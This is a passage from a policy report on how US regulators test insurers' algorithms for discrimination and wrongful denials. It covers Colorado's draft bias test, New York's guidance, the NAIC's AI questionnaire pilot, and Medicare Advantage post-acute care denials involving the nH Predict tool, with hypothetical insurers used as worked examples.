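This shifts the burden of proof to the insurer, which controls the model and the data. It also creates a problem for small companies and small groups. Tamarack would need roughly 140 API applicants to pass even if it measured no gap, and nearly 400 if it measured a gap of 2 points. The regulator would have to decide what happens while the company waits for more applicants. Huang and Hooker suggest collecting more data or following an escalation procedure that the regulator set in advance.

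The alternative does not correct for wrong race labels, and it could make a false pass look more convincing. If the insurer with a true gap of 6 points and a measured gap of 3.8 had as many applicants as Tamarack, its 90 percent range would run from about 2.8 to 4.8 points, entirely within the limit. It would receive a formal finding that its decisions were acceptable, and nothing in the result would show that the wrong labels had hidden part of the gap.

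### The life insurers' counter-draft

In comments to Colorado's commissioner, the American Academy of Actuaries (2023) supported the overall effort to prevent unfair discrimination and offered suggestions on the design of the data tests. According to Xin and colleagues, insurers objected that the draft was too prescriptive and left them little choice in how to set up the regressions.

The American Council of Life Insurers, the life insurers' trade association, presented its own version of the test on 17 June 2024 (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*). Xin and colleagues describe three main differences from Colorado's draft. Insurers would have more freedom to choose the allowed factors and the outcomes they test. They could estimate race with BIFSG, with the older version that leaves out first names, or with another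 approved method. The regression would also adjust for the output of the insurer's own model.

Adjusting for the model's output would change the purpose of the test. Suppose Tamarack's model rates 80 percent of white applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants as low-risk. Tamarack approves 95 percent of low-risk applicants and 64 percent of the others, regardless of race. It therefore approves 88.8 percent of white applicants and 82.6 percent of Black applicants, the same 6.2-point gap as before. The gap disappears once the regression adjusts for the model's rating, as Larkfield's did when the regression adjusted for credit score. Tamarack would have gone on to further testing under the Division's draft but would pass under the counter-draft.

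The insurers' approach could still catch some discrimination. If Tamarack's staff overrode the model more often for white applicants, the gap would remain after the adjustment. But the approach would assume that the model's ratings are fair, which is the main thing the 2021 law requires insurers to test. The insurers could reply that ratings meet the law's "reasonable correlation" standard if they accurately predict deaths. If so, the better test would compare the ratings with deaths in each group, which neither draft requires.

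The American Academy of Actuaries (2024) commented on the counter-draft in July, and the Division met with the life insurers on 3 September to clarify it. The Academy wrote again that month. A year later, when the governance rules expanded to car and health insurers, Alvarez and colleagues reported that the testing standards were still under consideration.

### An open-ended waiver

The delay left a gap in the governance regulation, which requires insurers to describe the tests they ran under the Division's standards. Life insurers asked what to write in their first annual reports, due in December 2024, and the Division told them in October 2024 to leave the description out. A year later, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025) extended this guidance to the reports due in December 2025, but the Division still expected later reports to describe the testing.

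On 10 June 2026 the Division dropped that expectation. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the reissued bulletin extends the waiver to car insurers and health plans, three weeks before their first annual reports were due. For each type of insurance, the waiver lasts until the Division adopts a test. The rest of the regulation still applies, so insurers must document how they manage their models. Nearly five years after the governor signed the law, they do not have to report whether those models disadvantage customers of any race.

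Colorado has also moved away from testing in areas other than insurance. The general AI act that legislators passed in 2024 would have required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to assess their systems regularly for discrimination. In May 2026, before those duties took effect, Senate Bill 26-189 replaced most of them with duties to notify people.

Since July 2023, New York City has required a bias test for software that helps employers choose among job candidates. Each year an independent auditor must compare how often the software selects people of different races and sexes, and the employer must publish a summary. The law sets no limit on the difference, so an employer cannot fail the audit. Employers also judge for themselves whether their software influences hiring enough for the law to apply. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*,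 checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18, but could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of possible non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

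## Governance guidance from state insurance regulators

Most state insurance regulators have issued guidance on how insurers should manage their models, rather than drafting a bias test like Colorado's. In 2026, twelve states tried out a shared questionnaire for checking what insurers do. Colorado's governance regulation is binding, but the guidance in most other states only explains how the regulator interprets existing laws.

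### The 2023 bulletin

In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, a template that a state's insurance commissioner can issue to every insurer licensed there. The bulletin is neither a model law nor a regulation (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). According to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026), 23 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted the bulletin by early 2026.

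The bulletin starts from existing law, under which an insurer's decisions must not be inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious or unfairly discriminatory, whatever tools it uses. Because AI can make violations more likely, the commissioners expect every insurer to keep a written program for its AI systems. The program should cover governance, risk controls and internal audit, and apply from a system's design to its retirement. Senior managers should run it and answer to the board or a board committee. Insurers should also have a process for telling customers that AI systems are in use.

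An insurer should base the strictness of its controls on its own assessment of the risk to consumers. The insurer should consider what kind of decision the system supports, how much harm a mistake could do, how much people are involved in the final decision, how well it can explain the result, and how much it relies on outside suppliers.

An insurer remains responsible for systems it buys. It should investigate a supplier before signing a contract, which should, where appropriate, let the insurer audit the supplier and require the supplier to cooperate with regulators. The commissioners are less demanding about testing. Insurers should validate their models and retest them for drift, but the bulletin only encourages them to check the results for bias or unfair discrimination. It names no measure or limit, and insurers may show that they comply with the law in other ways.

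In an investigation or a market conduct examination (an inspection of how an insurer treats customers), an examiner may request the written program, evidence that the insurer follows it, model inventories, validation records, and supplier contracts. The examiner may also ask about a particular model's outcomes. Regulators who adopted the bulletin can therefore request outcome test figures, but they have no standard for judging them.

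The bulletin also defines an "adverse consumer outcome" narrowly, as a decision that hurts a customer in a way that violates standards the insurance department already enforces. Larkfield's $180 gap would not count in a state with only the traditional rate standard, so the company could follow the bulletin carefully and have no reason to look for the gap.

### New York's search for disproportionate effects

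In July 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which covers underwriting and pricing that rely on AI systems or external consumer data. Like the bulletin, it is guidance on existing law and calls for board oversight, documentation and control over suppliers. It goes further by also setting out a sequence of checks on results.

The insurer first assesses whether its model has a disproportionate adverse effect on similarly situated customers or on a protected group. It can stop if it finds no such effect. Otherwise, it needs a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation for the difference, and without one it should change the model and test again. Even with a good explanation, the insurer should look for another variable or method that would disadvantage the group less and still reasonably meet its business needs, and switch if it finds one.

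Suppose Tamarack Life, the fictional life insurer from the Colorado example, sold policies in New York. It approves 88.8 percent of its 30,000 white applicants and 82.6 percent of its 4,000 Black applicants. The letter lists several measures an insurer might use, and the table applies five of them to these applicants.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio (one group's approval rate divided by the other's) | 82.6 ÷ 88.8 | 0.93 |
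| Denial odds ratio | (17.4 ÷ 82.6) ÷ (11.2 ÷ 88.8) | 1.67 |
| Marginal effect (difference in rates) | 88.8 − 82.6 | 6.2 points |
| Standardised mean difference (gap divided by the typical spread of results) | 6.2 ÷ 34.9 | 0.18 |
| z-test (gap divided by its standard error) | 6.2 ÷ 0.626 | 9.9 |

The gap looks small on some measures and large on others. Tamarack's adverse impact ratio is 0.93, comfortably above the 0.8 below which US employment regulators traditionally see a warning sign. Its standardised difference is below 0.2, a value statisticians often call small. But a Black applicant's odds of refusal are two-thirds higher than a white applicant's, and the z-test indicates that the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. New York sets no threshold for any of these measures, so Tamarack would have to decide for itself whether it had found a disproportionate effect.

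The search for alternatives is the most useful part of the letter. Suppose Tamarack removes home ownership from its model, the gap falls to 5 points, and the predictions barely get worse. It should then leave home ownership out, even though it has some predictive value. Under Colorado's draft, the variable would have failed no matter how much worse the predictions were without it. A credit-based score that causes much of the gap but also predicts deaths well is a harder case. New York lets the insurer judge whether a weaker model would still meet its needs, and the insurer has an interest in deciding that it would not.

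New York insurers keep the results of these checks and show them to the Department when it asks. The letter does not require them to publish the results or file them routinely, so the public cannot tell how many insurers found a gap or changed a model because of one.

### The questionnaire, exhibit by exhibit

In the summer of 2025, an NAIC working group on big data and AI proposed the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of forms to help examiners see how insurers use and control AI. The group has since renamed it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement because the old name caused confusion about its purpose, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026). The forms do not produce a rating or certify an insurer. Examiners can use all or part of them in a market conduct examination, a financial review, or a separate inquiry.

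The working group has revised the forms repeatedly, and the NAIC (2026) presented version 5.0 on 31 August. The table shows how Larkfield might fill in that version for its credit-based pricing model.

| Form | What the insurer reports | Larkfield's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibit A | Number and type of AI models in each part of the business | One pricing model with "direct consumer impact" |
| Exhibit B | Who runs the AI program, and how the insurer tests, buys and monitors systems | References to pages in its written program |
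| Exhibit C | Details of high-risk models, including limits and tests | Possibly nothing, if Larkfield rates the model as moderate risk |
| Exhibit D | Types of data in each model, and their sources | An insurance score from an outside supplier |

In Exhibit A, an insurer counts its models in 13 areas, from marketing and claims to reinsurance. It separates models with direct consumer impact from those that could materially affect its finances. A model has direct consumer impact if it makes or advises on decisions such as premiums, eligibility or claim denials. The count therefore shows where models could affect people but not what effects they had. The examiner can also request an inventory in which the insurer describes each model's use, risk level and impact on consumers.

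Exhibit B comes as either a set of open questions or a checklist. The open questions cover board reporting, independent validation, suppliers, and how the insurer finds and fixes errors in systems that affect customers. The checklist covers similar topics, and the insurer cites the document and page where its program addresses each one. One item is whether the insurer identifies, tracks and addresses complaints about AI systems. From the answer, an examiner learns that a complaints process exists, but not how many people complained or whether they were right.

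Exhibit C has 15 questions about each model, including its version, purpose, supplier, limitations, and whether it replaces a human decision or only informs one. The insurer describes how it tests the model's output for accuracy, drift and unfair discrimination, and gives the date of the last test. This is the closest the forms come to an outcome test. An insurer that had compared premiums by race could report the result here, but one that had tested only for accuracy could answer by saying so. The insurer also sets the criteria for high risk and should consider materiality, which the forms define by the dollar amount that would change an examiner's view of the insurer's finances. But a model can overcharge one group and undercharge another without changing the insurer's total income.

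Exhibit D lists 24 types of data, with a line for others. They include credit and insurance scores, income, education, social media, driving behaviour, facial analysis, age, gender and race. The insurer says how it uses each type and whether the data came from inside the company. An examiner could use the answers to find likely proxies for race, such as home location, but would need data on prices or approvals to learn whether those proxies cause a gap between racial groups.

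The forms do not require insurers to report prices, approvals or denials by group, but they could still have helped with Allstate's retention models. The definitions list price optimization as an example of a pricing use and retention modelling as an example of an underwriting use, so an insurer completing Exhibit A would have to consider both. An honest inventory would have alerted Nevada's officials to Allstate's model, though they would still have needed something like Maryland's customer table to see who paid more.

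### The twelve-state pilot

The plan for the pilot, NAIC's *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026), named ten states: Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. California and Louisiana joined later. The draft set the start for January, but NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) gives March as the official start. The pilot was to run through September, although some states might finish later.

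Each state in the pilot chose which companies to include, mainly insurers based there, and could change the questions. Some states added the forms to examinations already planned, while others sent them as a separate questionnaire. State officials met almost weekly to compare experiences. This flexibility made the pilot easier to run but will make its results harder to combine, because states may have asked different kinds of insurers different questions.

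The pilot's planners wanted to know whether the forms help insurers explain their governance and help regulators understand it, what needs improving, and what training examiners need. They did not set out to measure whether insurers with better answers treat customers better, so the pilot could meet its goals without showing that the forms protect anyone.

#### Changes during the pilot

The most important change in version 5.0 is its treatment of generalized linear models, which insurers typically use to set car and home prices. These models estimate how much each factor, such as a driver's age, adds to or multiplies expected claims. Several commenters had asked the working group to leave them out, but version 5.0 describes them as a form of machine learning that carries a risk of unfair discrimination. It also gives them their own columns in Exhibit A, beside generative AI and other models,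 so a regulator can decide which types to pursue.

Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* (2026) reported in September that the NAIC was widening the pilot. Earlier drafts had already mentioned machine learning, so the practical change was mainly to make clear that the pilot covers older pricing methods. This matters a great deal for the cases in the earlier sections, because if the working group had excluded these methods, many insurers could have left credit scores out of their answers on the grounds that the formula using them was too simple to count as AI.

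The working group also added an explicit request for the model inventory, along with questions about explaining a model's decisions and overseeing suppliers. Insurers must now name the document and page that supports each checklist answer, so an examiner can look up what the insurer has written.

The NAIC planned to take comments on version 5.0 for 30 days in September and on version 6.0 for 14 days in October, then consider adopting version 7.0 at its autumn meeting. NAIC's *Events & Meetings* (2026) lists that meeting for 14 to 17 November in Dallas. It is not clear whether the commissioners adopted the forms there.

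### Objections from insurers

Before the pilot began, trade groups for life, health, property, mutual and reinsurance companies objected in a joint letter. Hilton reports their complaints that the pilot was voluntary for regulators but compulsory for companies, that it had no fixed length, and that a state could penalise a company over what it disclosed. They wanted participation to be voluntary for companies too, and wanted regulators to use the answers only to improve the forms.

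The regulators gave way on some of this by setting an end date and scheduling two rounds of public comment before adoption. Michael Humphreys, Pennsylvania's commissioner and then the chair of the working group, responded on compulsion that the NAIC cannot bind states and that each state would decide how to proceed, according to November minutes (NAIC, 2025). The final plan did not protect companies from enforcement, and it specified that the pilot did not prevent states from taking other regulatory action on AI. Immunity might have produced franker answers, but examiners would have had to ignore any breach they found.

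Many of the other complaints were about the workload. NAMIC, the mutual insurers' association, wanted companies to say only whether they use AI in each area, because counting models is laborious and one model may fall under several headings. The criticism is fair if the counts are taken as a measure of risk, since an insurer with one harmful pricing model may report fewer models than an insurer with twenty harmless chatbots. The regulators kept the counts to learn how widely insurers use AI. But they deleted questions about "indirect" effects, let states set a materiality threshold, and advised examiners to start with Exhibit A and stop there if an insurer's use of AI is limited.

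A member company of APCIA, the property and casualty insurers' trade group, worried that the questions would become legal requirements in practice. If an examiner asks which page of an insurer's solvency assessment covers AI, the insurer may feel obliged to write one. The working group added a statement that the questions do not create new requirements, but insurers will probably still feel pressure because they know a blank answer may attract attention. That pressure may also be the forms' main benefit. Doug Ommen, Iowa's commissioner, told the working group that companies could use the forms to audit themselves.

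#### Confidentiality and suppliers

Insurers also feared exposing their own and their suppliers' trade secrets. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association wanted narrower questions so that its members would not break confidentiality agreements with AI suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Blue Cross Advocates for Less Regulation of AI by States*. Others pointed out that companies cannot describe the training data of large general-purpose models, because the developers do not disclose it. The American Council of Life Insurers proposed deleting Exhibit D.

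The regulators kept Exhibit D and replied that the confidentiality law of the state making the request would protect the answers. Examiners should cite that law when they ask. The reply only partly resolves the concern about suppliers' secrets, because a state's promise of confidentiality does not release an insurer from its contract. But regulators still have a reason to ask, since an insurer that cannot tell them how a purchased model works may not know enough to supervise it. The bulletin's advice on contracts was meant to prevent this problem.

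Another NAIC group has drafted a framework under which companies that sell pricing and underwriting models to car and home insurers would register directly with regulators. NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026) record 11 comment letters on the draft. Some commenters objected that suppliers would have to certify compliance they cannot control, since the insurer decides how to use the model.

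### Objections from consumer advocates

For consumer advocates, the more basic problem is that an insurer can produce good paperwork while its decisions harm people. Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice, a consumer group, has long argued that regulators should make insurers test the results for consumers rather than rely on the insurers' descriptions of their procedures. Larkfield's answers in the table above support his argument, because they could all be complete and truthful without revealing the gap.

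Early drafts of Exhibit A included questions about consumer complaints, but the working group removed them by November 2025 after receiving comments. Amanda Theisen, an Iowa regulator, said that the information was important and that regulators might find another way to collect it. Complaints are an imperfect measure because customers who don't know that a model raised their price will rarely complain about it. Still, a sudden rise in complaints after an insurer introduced a new claims system would be evidence of the system's effects. Asking whether the insurer tracks complaints does not tell the examiner how many it received.

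Other advocates have focused on what customers can do about a bad decision. At the November meeting, Peter Kochenburger, a law professor who represents consumers at the NAIC, warned that delaying a separate model law would delay customers' rights to review and correct the information insurers use. Eric Ellsworth of Checkbook Health asked who is in charge when an AI system makes a decision, and how a customer can challenge it.

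Humphreys replied that the NAIC had not decided what to do about a model law and that he wanted to poll its members on disclosure to consumers. He also said the pilot could inform the law by exposing gaps in regulation. He put off Ellsworth's question and asked for line-by-line comments on the forms. The regulators' position is reasonable as a first step, because they cannot test models they do not know about, but it answers the objection only if they later test some of the models they find.

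### What the examinations have found

The NAIC has published no findings from the pilot about any insurer's models or their effects on customers. Its minutes and slides cover the schedule, comments on the forms and changes to their wording. There is no known public case in which an examiner used the bulletin or the forms to uncover a harmful model. Because insurers' answers are confidential, examiners may have found problems privately, but the public would still have no evidence that the approach works.

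The closest thing to evidence about insurers' practice is what Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, the credit rating agency, told the working group in August 2026. He said that when he asks companies about governance, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop, meaning that a person supervises the system. Most of these answers came in conversation, and he had not seen much documentation. AM Best does not collect this information formally, so his account is only an impression from one agency's meetings. It still suggests that the forms could be useful, because examiners would have to see documents.

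Imsirovic also suggested that an insurer could offer better evidence than a written policy, such as an example of a person overruling a system, or of monitoring that led the insurer to change a threshold or restrict a model's use. He called a dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to any change. An examiner could add requests for such examples to Exhibit C without requiring data on race or agreeing on a limit. The answers would show whether the insurer corrects the mistakes it notices, but not how many it misses.

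He also warned that a list of approved models may not capture the risk. The UK's AI Security Institute found that giving models ten times as much computing budget, without retraining them, improved their performance on simulated cyberattacks by 59 percent. An insurer could likewise give an unchanged model more tools or permission to pay claims, and its name in the inventory would stay the same.

Some states are now gathering information or writing stricter rules themselves. In November 2026 California's insurance department, which was also in the pilot, announced a survey of how insurers use AI, who oversees it, and the role of suppliers. Answers are due on 30 December. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that the department will also hold a public workshop on 15 December and use the survey and workshop to decide whether consumers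 need more safeguards. The survey covers governance and the effects on insurers' operations, so it too may provide little information about what happens to customers.

Connecticut, another pilot state, has proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims (Rodriguez, 2026). Insurers would also need a way to halt unauthorized actions by an AI system. If the tests cover only accuracy and reliability, Connecticut will have a stricter process rule. If insurers must also compare results between groups of customers, the state will have to decide which factors to allow and what gaps are acceptable, the same choices that have delayed Colorado's test.

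## Algorithms and care denials in Medicare Advantage

A process rule is easier to study in private health plans for older Americans than in the state insurance guidance, because a binding federal rule governs how these plans decide whether to cover care, and investigators have repeatedly counted how often they refuse to pay for it.

Medicare is the federal health insurance program for people aged 65 and over. In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals and doctors for the care they provide. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each member, and the insurer must cover nearly everything that traditional Medicare covers. Insurers therefore gain, at least in the short run, when members use less care. By 2023 more than half of the people eligible for Medicare had chosen a private plan.

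Traditional Medicare mostly checks claims after treatment. Private plans often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating the patient. Software may approve a request at once. If it does not, a nurse or doctor compares the request with Medicare's coverage rules. A patient can appeal a denial to the plan, and if the plan stands by its decision, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Further appeals go to an administrative hearing, then an appeals council, then a federal court.

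Disputes are most common over post-acute care, the treatment that follows a hospital stay. Skilled nursing facilities offer short-term nursing and therapy, inpatient rehabilitation facilities offer more intensive therapy, and long-term acute care hospitals treat people who remain critically ill. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, puts the average cost to traditional Medicare in 2022 at $14,650 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility and $1,907 for 30 days of nursing visits at home. An insurer that sends a patient home instead could save more than $12,000.

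### nH Predict

NaviHealth, a company that manages post-acute care for insurers, uses the nH Predict tool to estimate how much care a patient will need, based on what happened to similar patients. One naviHealth document appears to predict that a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility on 3 June 2019 would need 16.6 days of care. According to the patient's attorney, naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17.

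Optum, which has the same parent company as UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought naviHealth in May 2020. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare moved its Medicare Advantage members' post-acute care to naviHealth. A presentation from January 2022 describes a naviHealth coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation is wrong if it implies that the algorithm decided admissions.

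NaviHealth gave a similar answer to Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT. It called the tool a guide to the help a patient may need and denied using it to make coverage determinations. Ross and Herman also reported that UnitedHealthcare set performance goals that required staff to follow the algorithm's recommendations closely. Both accounts can be true, because if managers penalize employees for departing from a prediction, it can determine the outcome even though a person signs every decision.

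A November 2023 lawsuit accuses UnitedHealth of relying on the algorithm improperly, according to testimony submitted to the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2025). Other health insurers face class actions over their alleged use of algorithms to deny claims, according to a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, *CMS Releases Guidance on Coverage Criteria, Use of AI and More*.

### The federal rule on algorithms

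In April 2023, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) finalized a rule that has applied to coverage since 1 January 2024. It requires a plan to judge medical necessity from the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes, using Medicare's coverage criteria. A plan may add its own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and it must publish them with the supporting clinical evidence. When CMS discussed algorithms in the rule's preamble, it told plans to rely on the individual patient's circumstances.

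CMS gave more detail in a memo to insurers, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024). Suppose Ruth, who is 82, enters a skilled nursing facility after hip surgery, and a tool predicts that she will need 17 days there. Her plan may use that prediction to prepare for her discharge. But it must reassess her before it stops paying, and it can end coverage only if she no longer needs that level of care. If Ruth appeals, the plan has to prove that its decision is correct. CMS also said that plans may not use AI to change coverage criteria over time, and told them to check a tool for bias before using it.

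Under the memo, insurers may not end care because of a prediction "alone". Suppose a nurse who knows about the 17-day prediction examines Ruth on day 16 and writes that she can manage at home. An auditor would find an individual assessment in the file but couldn't tell whether the nurse would have reached the same view without the prediction. The subcommittee's staff similarly criticised CMS for not explaining how insurers should keep a predicted length of stay from influencing the assessment.

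Data on many patients would be more informative than Ruth's file. If nurses are judging each patient's condition, some stays should end well before the predicted day and others well after it. If a large share end on the predicted day, the tool is probably making the decision. CMS has no routine way to run this comparison because in 2024 it declined to make insurers report which software or AI tools contributed to their decisions. It reasoned that the information was not worth the effort to collect. In April 2025 the agency also left proposed restrictions on plans' use of AI out of its annual rule, according to *CMS Rule Fails to Put Restrictions on Medicare Advantage Plans' AI Use* (Skilled Nursing News, 2025).

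### Denial rates by insurer and year

The subcommittee obtained figures that insurers did not have to give CMS. It asked UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together cover nearly 60 percent of Medicare Advantage members, for their prior authorization requests and denials from 2019 to 2022, broken down by type of facility. The combined rates for Humana and CVS below are calculated from those figures.

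| Share of requests denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, all post-acute care | 8.7% | 10.9% | 16.3% | 22.7% |
| Humana, all post-acute care | 20.7% | 20.2% | 22.1% | 24.6% |
| CVS, all post-acute care | 24.1% | 24.6% | 24.5% | 25.9% |
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing only | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana, skilled nursing only | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
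| CVS, skilled nursing only | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's denials of skilled nursing rose ninefold while its denial rate for all kinds of care went from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. Post-acute care makes up a small part of all requests, so a regulator who had only the overall rate would have seen almost no sign of the increase.

The table is weaker evidence about nH Predict. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing had already tripled in 2020, the year before naviHealth took over. Humana had contracted with naviHealth since 2017, and its rate was lower in 2022 than in 2019. UnitedHealthcare's rate also started far below its competitors' and rose roughly to their level. An algorithm may have contributed to the increase, but so may a decision to become as strict as competitors.

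It is also hard to tell whether the federal rule reduced denials. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) examined requests from June 2024, five months after the rule took effect. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from Becker's, gives the results by insurer, and the table compares them with the subcommittee's figures for 2022.

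| Share of requests denied | Rehabilitation, 2022 | Rehabilitation, June 2024 | Long-term hospital, 2022 | Long-term hospital, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 71.4% | 66% | 83.7% | 71% |
| Humana | 51.3% | 54% | 61.4% | 72% |
| CVS | 48.1% | 51% | 72.5% | 80% |

Four of the six rates rose. One month is a short period to compare with a year, and the mix of patients may have changed, but the figures show no sign of a general fall. Humana's skilled nursing denials also rose, from 6.3 to 13.5 percent, according to a letter to the company published by Senator Richard Blumenthal's office (*Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*).

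These figures all concern admission. The more direct complaint about nH Predict is that it determines when payment stops, and the public data barely cover that decision. In their 2026 letters, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley asked the three insurers how many notices ending skilled nursing coverage they had sent each year, how long patients had stayed beforehand, and how many appeals succeeded. They requested replies by 28 July.

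### What appeals can prove

A denial rate does not show how many denials were wrong, so researchers often look at appeals. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, counts 52.8 million decisions, including 4.1 million full or partial denials. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) gives the inspector general's rates for each type of facility in June 2024. The last column multiplies the share of denials that patients appealed by the share of appeals they won.

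| | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Won appeals as a share of all denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Skilled nursing, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17.1% |
| Rehabilitation, June 2024 | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13.3% |
| Long-term hospital, June 2024 | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13.0% |

If an insurer reverses a denial only when the denial was wrong, the last column is the smallest possible share of wrong denials. For all services in 2024, that is about 380,000 denials. The true share depends on a quantity that nobody observes:

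$$\text{share of denials that were wrong}=a\,w+(1-a)\,u$$

Here *a* is the share of denials that patients appeal, *w* is the share of appeals they win, and *u* is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The formula assumes that the insurer was right whenever an appeal failed. Out of 1,000 skilled nursing denials, patients appeal 180 and win 171. With these appeal figures, the share of the 1,000 that were wrongly denied could be anywhere from 17 percent, if the insurer was right about all 820 unappealed denials, to 99 percent, if it was wrong about all of them.

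The 95 percent success rate of appeals is weak evidence of how many unappealed denials were wrong, because doctors and families choose which denials to appeal. They probably choose the ones with the strongest medical case, but they may also give up on good cases because the patient is too ill to wait or the family doesn't know how to appeal.

A random sample of denials avoids this problem, and HHS OIG had already drawn one. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, published in April 2022, used a sample of 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued from 1 to 7 June 2019. After staff removed ineligible cases, 247 prior authorization denials and 183 payment denials remained, according to Mondaq's *HHS OIG Report on Prior Authorizations Under Medicare Advantage*. Coding experts checked every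 case, and physicians read the medical records for some of them. They found that 13 percent of the denied prior authorization requests and 18 percent of the denied payment requests met Medicare's rules, so the insurers should have approved them. At the 13 percent rate, the 15 insurers would have wrongly refused 84,812 prior authorization requests in 2019.

This sample allows a rough estimate of *u*, the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. KFF reports that patients appealed 7.5 percent of prior authorization denials in 2019 and won more than eight in ten appeals, so won appeals made up about 6 percent of all denials. If 13 percent of all denials were wrong, the remaining 7 percent came from the 92.5 percent that nobody appealed, which makes *u* about 7.6 percent. Allowing for sampling error, *u* could be about 3 to 12 percent, far below the 80 percent one would infer from the appeals.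 Even so, more than half of the wrong denials probably went unappealed. The calculation combines two sources that cover somewhat different insurers, and *u* may be much higher for skilled nursing, which the sample was too small to isolate.

The minimum is open to dispute. A doctor may win an appeal by sending records that were missing from the original request, in which case the first decision was reasonable on the information available. KFF also points out that a plan may reverse a denial to avoid sending the case to the independent reviewer, because a loss there lowers the plan's official quality rating. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of the skilled nursing denials that patients appealed. This could mean that nearly all of them were wrong, or that the company concedes almost automatically. Either way, whether a patient got the care depended heavily on whether somebody appealed.

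AHIP, the health insurers' trade group, replied that the inspector general had ignored missing documentation and well-known problems with the cost and quality of post-acute care. Its point about quality has some support from studies, mostly of data from 2018 or earlier, that found Medicare Advantage members used less post-acute care than people in traditional Medicare and did equally well or better. But a plan must pay for care that meets Medicare's criteria, even if a cheaper setting might have worked.

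### What internal documents added

CVS's denial rate for post-acute care hardly changed, so an outcome test based on rates would not have flagged the company. A count of denials would have been more useful, since post-acute denials rose by about 70 percent from 2019 to 2022 while membership grew by about 40 percent. The subcommittee learned more from the company's own documents. CVS had tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it threatened profits by approving too many requests that the company thought it should deny. In 2022 CVS set aside a plan to require prior authorization less often because the plan would have lost too much in savings.

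In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed a person's review, according to an internal committee's minutes. Reviews became faster and denials increased. According to the minutes, denials increased because of evidence that reviewers had previously missed. The committee tentatively approved the model a month later. The explanation may be correct, and the company could have checked it by having independent clinicians re-examine a random sample of the extra denials, as the inspector general did with insurers' denials in 2019.

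Another UnitedHealthcare group discussed using machine learning to identify denials that patients were likely to appeal. The group said it wanted to make the correct decision earlier, which would help those patients. But if an insurer corrected only these cases, its appeal record would improve and a regulator who relied on reversal rates would see progress, even though people who never appeal would be no better off.

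Outcome data therefore showed UnitedHealthcare's ninefold increase, and documents showed how CVS weighed approvals against profit. The inspector general's case reviews found that insurers wrongly denied care because they applied clinical criteria that Medicare does not have, asked for unnecessary documents, and made manual and system errors. Routine CMS audits in 2015 had already found denials with no good clinical basis in 56 percent of the insurer contracts audited, yet the inspector general still found wrong denials in 2019.

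None of this evidence isolates the effect of nH Predict. According to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), naviHealth handled half of all skilled nursing requests in June 2024 and denied 14 percent of them. Insurers that handled requests themselves denied 11 percent, and other contractors denied 9 percent. The insurers that hire naviHealth may have different patients or stricter policies, and the figures do not separate decisions made with the tool from those made without it. Plans also denied 40 percent of requests for skilled care from people already living in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent from everyone else, a disparity that a review of one company's procedures might never reveal.

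### The figures plans must now publish

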